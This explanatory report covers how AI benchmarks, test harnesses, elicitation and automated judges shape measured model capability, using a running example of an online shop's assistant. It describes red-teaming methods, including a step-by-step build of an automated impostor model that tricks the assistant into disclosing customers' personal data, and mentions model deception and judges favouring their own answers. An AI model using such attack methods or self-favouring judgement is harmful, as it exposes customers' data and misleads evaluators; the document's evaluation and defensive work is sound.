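To find out how often designers make this case, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out irrelevant articles, which left 522. A team of 29 experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They recorded how each article defined its phenomenon, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

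Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined their phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has many possible meanings. Only about 41% of the articles had a widely agreed definition. A contested definition is still better than none, because readers can then see which version of harmlessness the score refers to.

A benchmark's items are a sample from all the items its designers could have used. In 12.3% of the articles, the designers took items only from datasets that were easy to obtain, which statisticians call convenience sampling. In another 27.0%, they did so for part of the benchmark. Only 17.1% of the articles chose any items at random from a defined range of tasks. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of convenience sampling with AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work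 with by hand, so a model's score on them doesn't predict how well it handles large numbers.

Of the articles, 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid. This count is generous because it includes articles whose designers merely suggested that their tasks captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. About a third of the articles (35.2%) compared their results with those from another benchmark of a similar phenomenon, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models.

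These percentages are approximate. When two experts coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference articles, so it leaves out tests that AI companies publish without peer review, including many used to support safety claims.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

- Define the phenomenon, state what the benchmark leaves out, and measure separate components separately.
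- Control for other skills. If answers must follow a strict format, test whether the model can produce that format.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks, and include reworded versions, because small changes in wording can alter a model's answer.
- When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
- Prepare for contamination by keeping some items private.
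- Report the sample size and the uncertainty of each score.
- Study the failures. If models fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon, change the benchmark.
- Explain why the tasks and metric are a good measure of the phenomenon.

### Estimating validity from scores

Where many models have taken many tests, researchers can estimate convergent and discriminant validity with a *latent factor model*. This is a statistical model that explains a large number of scores by a small number of hidden properties, called factors. In its simplest form it is

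x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one AI model's test scores and f is the list of its hidden abilities. L is a table of "loadings", which measure how strongly each test depends on each ability, and e is the error specific to each test, caused for example by a confusing instruction. Researchers observe only the scores, so they look for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tests.

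Suppose two mathematics tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor, and a history quiz has a loading of 0.1. If the scores are standardized and the errors are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. The mathematics tests then correlate with each other at 0.56, while the first correlates with the history quiz at only 0.08. This suggests that the mathematics tests share something the history quiz lacks. If the history quiz had a loading of 0.75 instead, it would correlate with the mathematics tests at 0.60 and 0.53, and the scores would be no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

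A correlation between test scores doesn't show what the tests have in common, which could be the ability named in their titles, overlapping training data or the size of the models. Size is a particular problem because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that size affects scores on safety benchmarks too, so a developer could present a general gain in ability as a gain in safety. A developer can check for this by comparing its models' safety scores with their scores on tests of general ability.

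*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studies the effect of model size on benchmark scores. It uses the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks that range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between two parts was 0.64. In an ordinary latent factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the parts shared, and larger models scored higher on it. Kearns concludes that this factor is mainly a stand-in for size, as is the "artificial general ability" that earlier researchers had reported.

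Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", which includes size as an influence on the hidden abilities and lets scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, instead of the straight line the ordinary version assumes. It produced three main factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. One was strongest on simple counting and parsing, another on sarcasm and everyday causes, and another on keeping track of several steps.

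This is a more believable picture than a single general ability, but the evidence for it is limited. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the split probably comes mostly from the curve. Kearns also hid each of the 19 parts in turn and tried to predict its scores from the others. The new model beat its main rival on 12 of the 19 and had a lower average error, but the difference was not statistically significant. All the data came from one set of multiple-choice questions, none of which concerned safety. The method is promising for benchmarks with results from thousands of models, but few safety tests have that much data.

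### Legal categories as constructs

Terms in a law, such as "robustness" or "explainability", are constructs too, but a tester cannot choose their definitions. Legislators often leave such terms broad so that judges can apply them case by case. The EU AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without giving a number.

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the EU AI Act into benchmarks for language models. They derived technical requirements from six ethical principles in the Act and looked for existing benchmarks to measure each requirement. They then tested 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Some of the benchmarks match the legal terms much better than others.

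| Requirement | What the benchmark measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience to attack | Whether the model keeps to its instructions when it receives hand-written attack prompts | Attacks on other parts of the system |
| Interpretable outputs | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right | Why the model gave its answer |
| Respect for copyright | Whether the model reproduces text from certain well-known books | All other protected works |
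| Protection of personal data | Whether the model can supply, for instance, the email address of a named person | Personal data outside the test set |
| Explainability | Nothing, for lack of a suitable benchmark | The whole requirement |

All 12 models received a perfect score for protecting personal data, which Guldimann and colleagues treat as a failure of the benchmark. They could not see most of the models' training data, so they had to guess which personal details a model might have memorised. Even a better version would not support the shop's claim, because the shop's assistant can look up personal data in the order database without having memorised it.

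Guldimann and colleagues put every result on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them with equal weights, on the grounds that the Act doesn't rank its requirements. The total depends on how the results are averaged. GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.84 across principles but 0.81 across technical requirements. Averaging also lets polite language offset poor fairness, which legal duties do not normally allow.

They set no pass mark because no official standard stated what score would be enough to comply. They still concluded that none of the 12 models fully complied with the Act, mainly because developers had published too little about their training and training data, which a benchmark score cannot show.

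INSAIT (2024), one of the institutes behind the project, was less careful in its publicity. It announced that several leading models fell short of the Act's requirements, and that many scored only around 50% on cybersecurity and fairness. It later presented scores for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek under a headline about "regulatory flaws". A score of 50% is a shortfall only if the law requires more, and nobody had established that it did. For fairness, setting a pass mark would not be enough. AI Watch's *AI benchmarking* (2025), a European Commission page, warns that testers have no stable standard of what counts as fair or biased, so a precise score may create false certainty.

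### What widely used benchmarks leave out

The Act's rules for the most capable models concern large-scale risks, which general benchmarks measure poorly. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, points out that a model's overall capability does not determine whether it is dangerous. A test of general reasoning, for example, might not reveal that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Vanschoren therefore recommends separate tests for each risk, designed with specialists such as biologists and security experts. Even these tests may miss harms that nobody foresaw when writing them.

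Prandi and colleagues measured how far existing benchmarks cover these risks. They took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which appeared in the public documents of leading AI developers. They sorted the questions by the capabilities and propensities that the EU's Code of Practice lists as possible sources of systemic risk.

Only 844 questions, or 0.4%, related to loss of human control over AI. Of these, 813 fell under misalignment with human values, and most of those came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories. The other 31 were about power-seeking, self-reasoning and autonomy. Prandi and colleagues found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or automated AI research.

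Prandi and colleagues classed 88.2% of the questions as relevant to harmful manipulation, using a very broad definition. They included every question about false statements or social bias, and they counted ordinary factual questions as tests of false statements because a model can answer them wrongly. Only 642 questions directly concerned the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the questions as an automated judge. On 597 questions that experts had also labelled, its agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it seems to have made large mistakes, such as labelling 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, as tests of a model's tendency to use its capabilities harmfully. The expert-labelled sample was also too small to test the judge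 well on rare categories. If the judge had overlooked 20 questions about evading oversight, the sample would probably have contained none of them. The zeros are believable mainly because the benchmarks consist of exam questions, common-sense puzzles and questions about stereotypes, where nobody would expect to find a test of self-replication.

The count by Prandi and colleagues supports the conclusion that a high score on these six benchmarks is almost no evidence about loss of control. It does not show that nobody tests for such risks, because the study left out coding benchmarks, confidential tests by outside evaluators, and SecureBio's tests of biological risk, which it lists as in use at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

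### Difficulty and saturation

Items can be relevant and still uninformative if they are much too easy or too hard for the models under test. A formula from educational testing, which Kearns adapted for AI models, shows why. The chance that a model answers a multiple-choice item correctly is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the model's ability, β is the item's difficulty, α is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. Take an item with four options, so that c is 0.25, and let α be 1. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time, and a model one unit better does so about 80% of the time. On a much easier item, four units below the weaker model's ability, the same two models would score 98.7% and 99.5%. The gap in ability is unchanged, but the gap in scores has shrunk from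 17 points to less than one.

A benchmark is *saturated* when most models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The OpenLLM Leaderboard, the public ranking from which Kearns took the data, stopped accepting models in March 2025 because its six benchmarks no longer captured what newer models could do. The privacy benchmark in COMPL-AI was saturated from the outset, since every model tested scored perfectly.

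If items are so hard that every model fails, the developer can't tell whether the ability is years away or one version away. Easier items in the same benchmark can give some warning, because models will usually start to pass those first.

Claims about how often something happens in ordinary use need tests that reflect ordinary use. Most customers ask the shop's assistant simple questions, so a test of only difficult ones would exaggerate how often it discloses data. Difficult questions are better for comparing two versions of the assistant, because the two will rarely differ on easy ones.

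### Sampling the shop's conversations

The shop's claim covers logged-in customers who ask about orders, deliveries or refunds, and the shop plans to replay 6,000 past conversations. The most recent 6,000 would be the easiest to use, but they might all come from one week in December, when customers ask more about gifts and late parcels. Using only conversations staff had marked as resolved would be just as risky, because it would leave out the long and confused ones.

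A better method is stratified sampling. The shop lists every eligible conversation from the past year (about 600,000, at 50,000 a month), divides the list into groups that might differ in risk, and draws at random from each group in proportion to its size.

| Group | Share of conversations | Number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 55% | 3,300 |
| Deliveries | 28% | 1,680 |
| Refunds | 15% | 900 |
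| Any of these topics, where a second customer is involved | 2% | 120 |

The last group includes gifts, shared addresses and mistyped order numbers. The assistant is most likely to reveal someone else's data in these conversations, but the main sample has only 120 of them, too few to study closely. The shop can draw another 1,000 from this group, as long as it keeps them apart from the main sample. Suppose the assistant discloses data in 3% of the conversations in this group and never in the others. Because the group makes up 2% of all conversations, the overall rate is 0.6 per 1,000, which is below the shop's limit of 1 per 1,000. If the shop pooled the two samples, it would expect about 34 disclosures in 7,000 conversations, or almost 5 per 1,000, and would wrongly conclude that the assistant had failed. The shop's preset decision rule therefore applies only to the main 6,000.

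The shop should also reword a few hundred of the conversations to see whether disclosures depend on the exact phrasing. It should withhold some of the extra 1,000 from the engineers working on the assistant, because they might otherwise fix only the cases they have seen. Past conversations can't cover a service the shop hasn't launched, such as letting a customer collect a neighbour's parcel. The shop has to either write new test conversations for that service and report the results separately, or exclude the service from its claim.

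## How the test setup changes what a model appears able to do

Even with well-chosen tasks, a model's score depends on the software around it and the resources it receives. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, and 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Both results are accurate, so a claim about what the model can do has to state which setup it is based on.

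### What a harness does

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To carry out a task with many steps, such as breaking into a practice network, it needs a harness, which is software that runs the model in a loop. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the record of the task so far. The model replies with an action, such as a command to scan a computer for open connections. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

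A weak part anywhere in this loop can make a capable model fail. If the prompt is ambiguous, the model may solve the wrong problem. Without a command line, it can describe an attack but not carry it out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists remedies including prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to tools, and generating several answers and choosing the best.

Memory matters most on long tasks because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of a task outgrows that limit, the harness must drop or shorten the oldest parts. *Compaction* shortens the record by replacing earlier steps with a summary. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, when the harness used compaction. A test without it would have understated the model's ability.

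Retries can raise a score too, especially if the harness gives the model feedback on whether its answer was right. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models repeated attempts at questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Retries raised the share of questions solved by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. Even the smaller gain probably overstates the models' ability, because the scoring gave credit if any of the answers was right, and a real user would not know which one to pick.

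Testers also choose how much the model reasons before each action, and they can fine-tune it (train it further) for the task. Some developers test a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. The company that hosts the model can also affect the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that hosts may run the same model with a shorter memory or with its numbers stored less precisely, and advises evaluators to compare some early results with the developer's published scores.

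### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came mainly from how the test setup handled memory. OpenAI investigated this earlier model's score in July 2026 and published its findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past actions and some brief notes but not the plan behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used one sixth as many output tokens.

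ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, now tests some models in two ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
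|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

In the Standard harness, raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 points. It also cut the cost, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. In the adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a score of 96.7% with it set to none. Testers who had used only the Standard harness might have concluded that the games require heavy reasoning, when the model mostly needed to remember what it had worked out.

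GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses, but many news reports compared them, and TNW admits that its own coverage did too. With the Standard harness for both models, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

However, a standard harness doesn't affect all models equally. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the standard setup and 97.5% with an adapter, a gain of 48 points, compared with 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking with 81.2%, according to Faisal. As with the shop's two models, the order could change if each model had the harness that suits it best.

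### Elicitation, step by step

Elicitation is a series of experiments in which testers find out why a model fails and remove the causes unrelated to its ability. The same method can strengthen an attack on a system's safeguards. Suppose the shop has fixed the weaknesses that let its testers obtain personal data in 9 of 200 attempts. It now builds an automated impostor, a language model that tries to trick the assistant, and writes 400 scenarios, each with a false identity and a piece of data to obtain.

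1. Split the items. The shop sets aside 5 scenarios for exploration and 295 for tuning. It locks away the other 100, the *held-out* set.
2. Make a baseline run. With a plain harness, the impostor succeeds in 1 of the 295 tuning scenarios, or 0.3%.
3. Read the failures. In most of them, the impostor gave up after one refusal. In others, it invented order numbers in a format the shop doesn't use.
4. Change one thing at a time, and log each change and its effect. The shop lets the impostor start a new conversation after a refusal, then tells it the correct format, which any past customer would know. Successes rise to 21 of 295, or 7.1%.
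5. Freeze the setup, including the prompts, tools, budget and model versions.
6. Run the frozen setup once on the held-out scenarios. The impostor succeeds in 5 of 100, and the shop reports 5%.

The baseline seemed to support the shop's claim that an impostor succeeds in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. The final run refutes it.

The split follows the advice of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to use 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final run. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb because the number of items in each set is what matters, so a benchmark with 10,000 items does not need 7,000 for tuning.

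### How elicitation can overfit

Elicitation *overfits* when testers tune the setup to the particular items they are testing on, so that the score overstates how well the model would do on others. Chance alone can cause this. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 30 items, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. If luck varies independently from prompt to prompt, the best prompt will score about 67% on average, but only about 50% on new items. This is why the shop should report the 5% from its 100 held-out scenarios rather than 7.1%, although with so few scenarios the drop could itself be due to chance.

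Testers can also overfit by giving hints. If most of the tuning tasks hide a password in a configuration file, a prompt that tells the model to look there first will raise the score. A held-out set from the same benchmark may not expose the problem, because its tasks may hide passwords in the same place.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 models reached 95% on the benchmark's public games, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% in the standard setup. But Zeng and colleagues reran, at a higher reasoning setting, every game that scored below 80 and kept the better score. This rule can only raise the total, and it uses the first score to decide whether to try again. The gain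 is far too large for the reruns to explain all of it, but anyone can study the public games while building a harness, so the private games would be a better test.

### Why a rising score is a lower bound

The token budget limits how long a model can keep working. According to OpenAI, raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens on AISI's cyber ranges improved performance by up to 59%. If that is a relative gain, a model that completed 10 steps of an attack at the lower budget could complete up to about 16 at the higher one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones", its 32-step simulated intrusion, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

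Larger token budgets improve results, but each equal gain takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate on a set of shorter cyber tasks by about the same number of percentage points. If a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, the budget has doubled about 4.6 times, and each doubling has added about 5.4 points. At that rate, another 5.4 points would take a budget of 100 million tokens, and 5.4 more would take 200 million.

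A score that is still rising when testers stop is only a lower bound, because they have not seen where it would level off. McFadyen and colleagues check for this by measuring how steeply the score is rising at the end of the test:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here B is the full budget, y(B) is the score at that budget in percent, and g is the rise in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counts as level if g is below 1. If a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 41.5% with 10 million, g is about 5, so 41.5% is a lower bound even though the last 5 million tokens added only 1.5 points.

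McFadyen and colleagues found that the benefit of extra tokens varied greatly between benchmarks. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 points on average. However, the test had only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

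A model's performance may stop improving with more tokens because the harness is limiting it, so a level curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its own limit. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would probably have gained little from more tokens in a harness that kept discarding its reasoning.

### Cost per successful solve

A success rate doesn't reveal what a success costs an attacker. The cost per success is the total cost of all attempts, including the failures, divided by the number of successes. Suppose testers make 100 attempts at a hard cyber task at each of three budgets:

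| Token limit per attempt | Average cost per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.50 | 1 | $50 |
| 10 million | $2.40 | 10 | $24 |
| 50 million | $11.00 | 20 | $55 |

These invented prices are realistic, since AISI paid about $10 per run on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. As the budget grows, the cost per success first falls, because a very small budget rarely allows any success, and then rises, because failed attempts keep costing money after the model has made a fatal mistake. Even at a 10% success rate, an attacker here pays $24 per break-in, plus the cost of building the harness.

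AISI recommends looking for the token budget with the lowest cost per success, to measure capability without overspending. This works well for tasks an attacker can attempt many times, but less well for supporting a claim that a model *cannot* do something, because some tasks need one long attempt. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so testers who had stopped at the budget with the lowest cost per success could have missed them.

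### Fixed setups and METR's time horizon

Maximum elicitation makes models hard to compare, because one team may have worked harder on its harness than another. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, uses a largely fixed setup for its well-known *time horizon* measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes.

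METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they need. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success from task length. One common way to write such a curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length for a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance on a 2-hour task, 80% on a 30-minute task and 20% on an 8-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes. These are averages over many tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, yet it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

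METR keeps the tasks, the scoring and the curve-fitting the same for all models. It does some elicitation, choosing from a few existing harnesses and fixing spurious failures, but only on a separate development set. This is a compromise between using the same harness for every model and using the best possible harness for each.

In January 2026, METR replaced Vivaria, the software that ran its tests, with AISI's Inspect, and enlarged its task set from 170 to 228. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while an old GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. To measure the software's effect, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. Both models had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria, but the other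 three showed no significant difference. METR concluded that most of the change came from the new tasks and from chance. If it had tested only new models in the new system, it could not have separated these causes from real progress.

METR's time-horizon estimates become unreliable above 16 hours because METR has few tasks that long. Time-horizon estimates also depend on the token budget. AISI found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens moved the most capable models' 80% horizon on its cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has added longer tasks since May 2026, when the longest in the set took 12 hours. Newer models also gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. Giving every model the same budget can therefore understate how fast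 models are improving.

### Matching the test to the attacker

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the methods must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and must match the capabilities of potential misusers as well as the model's expected use. For example, if most customers will use a model through an ordinary coding tool, but a criminal group could build its own attack harness, the developer has to test both setups.

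The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their elicitation, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did not mention it. These five may have done the work without reporting it, but outsiders then cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model or the setup. OpenAI's account left a similar gap because, for some techniques, it did not specify which evaluations had used them.

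Testers checking a claim that a model cannot do a task can stop as soon as it succeeds under conditions that a relevant attacker could reproduce. If it keeps failing, they should continue until the score levels off or the budget exceeds anything such an attacker would spend. The budget should include a margin because the price of tokens is falling and next year's attacker will be able to afford more. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. If the testers run out of money before reaching either stopping point, they have only a lower bound on the model's ability and should report it as one.

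A test can also overstate the risk by using resources that no real attacker has. Suppose the shop's impostor obtains an address only after 3,000 attempts on one account, while the live website locks an account after five. That success is not evidence of a danger to customers as long as the lock works. Unrealistic feedback has the same effect. Someone breaking into a computer network can usually see whether an attempt has worked, but someone following a model's instructions for making a toxin cannot check after every step whether the instructions were right. A test that gave the model this information would exaggerate the risk.

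If a model fails with more resources than an attacker is likely to have, that is stronger evidence of inability than a failure under realistic conditions. If it succeeds, testers should reduce the budget, feedback and inside information until it fails. They can then compare the least it needed to succeed with what an attacker is likely to have.

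## Scoring answers and correcting for scoring errors

After a test run, a person or an automated scorer decides which attempts succeeded. Scorers sometimes pass bad work and fail good work. These mistakes matter most when the event being measured is rare. If 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a disclosure and the scorer wrongly flags 5 in 1,000, most of its flags will be false alarms.

### What each scoring method can miss

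Exact match compares an answer with a stored correct one. It almost never passes a wrong answer, but it rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. For example, *TinyV* (2025) notes that a checker can reject "f(x)=2x" because the stored answer has spaces. On four sets of mathematics problems, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that two rule-based checkers accepted between 78% and 95% of correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that this share falls to between 35% and 58% on general science questions. In the shop's test, a search for another customer's street name would have the same weakness, because it would miss a description such as "the house opposite the station".

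Executable tests run the model's work, or check whether a database or website ended up in the right state. They measure what the work does, but only in the cases the tests cover. When one study in Gupta and Joshi's review expanded the tests of a popular coding benchmark 80-fold, pass rates fell by up to 29%.

Rubrics suit advice and essays, which have no single right answer. They split quality into separate criteria, so they miss any fault that no criterion covers. *Xpertbench* (2026) warns that if an AI writes the criteria, a judge may reward a familiar style over professional merit.

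Human raters understand context, but they are slow and often disagree. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had language researchers choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Even after the study excluded one rater for poor quality, the other two agreed on only 66.5% of the pairs.

An automated judge can read thousands of answers and recognise correct ones that are worded unusually, but it tends to be lenient. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model judge passed 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and failed 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of right ones. Judges also sometimes refuse to give a score, which *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found mainly with questions about criminal law. If the scoring software counts a missing score as a pass, it may hide the most sensitive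 cases.

### Checking a judge against people

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. People label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the evaluators then compare the two. *SARSteer* (2025), which is about protecting audio models from misuse, gives the full comparison for 500 responses:

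| | Judge said unsafe | Judge said safe |
|---|---|---|
| People said unsafe | 183 | 3 |
| People said safe | 43 | 271 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real failures the judge catches, here 183 of 186, or 98.4%. *Specificity* is the share of acceptable responses it passes, here 271 of 314, or 86.3%. All 43 false alarms were refusals that went on to discuss the dangerous topic harmlessly. This judge would be useless for the shop because, with failures in 1 conversation in 1,000, it would raise about 137 false alarms for every real disclosure.

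Evaluators often report only raw agreement, which is 90.8% in this table. But where failures are rare, a judge that never flags anything will agree with people almost all the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each flagged items at random at their own overall rate. In the table it is 51.2%, which gives a kappa of 0.81. A judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0.

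Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that 85% raw agreement on a popular set of comparisons corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, which probably explains part of the gap. The study also found that a judge can be consistent and still wrong. Two judges gave almost the same verdicts across repeated tests but strongly favoured answers in a particular position.

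Judges that do well on ordinary material can fail on the output of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 outputs from attacks on four open models. An automated judge had flagged every one as harmful, but people found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Four other safety judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these outputs. Because the sample contains only outputs that the first judge flagged, it is harder than usual and can't show how many harmful outputs that judge missed. The safety judges were also fairly old models. Still, safeguard tests produce this kind of material, so judges need to be validated on it.

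Adding more judges may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges agreed with one another more than with human labels on all seven sets of graded criteria it tested.

### Position, length and family

When a judge compares two answers, the order in which they appear can decide the winner. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four judges 1,200 pairs in both orders. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that judges on average favoured the first answer in all five languages and on every criterion, including safety. Evaluators usually run both orders and count a reversal as a tie, which removes the bias but also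 discards any real preference in those pairs. The shop's judge reads one conversation at a time, so order would matter only if the shop used it to compare two versions of the assistant.

The evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. *PRIMEAPE* found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than humans did, while two small models favoured them slightly less than humans did. Norman and colleagues used a single set of instructions, so an evaluator using different instructions should measure the effect again.

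A judge model's preference for its own answers is more consistent. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers with the names hidden. To separate favouritism from answer quality, they compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank the other judges gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average, and the bias persisted without the scoring rubric.

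Awuni and colleagues found that judges had a similar preference for answers from other models in their family, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Text from their own family was easier for judges to predict, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. The shop should therefore choose a judge from a different family than its assistant.

### The correction formula

Suppose the shop runs a trial of 3,000 replayed conversations, and its judge flags 18 of them. That is 0.6%, six times the shop's limit of 1 in 1,000. In validation, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.995. Its flags are a mixture of real disclosures and false alarms:

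flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for automated judges. For the shop, it gives

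(0.006 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.001 / 0.895 ≈ 0.0011

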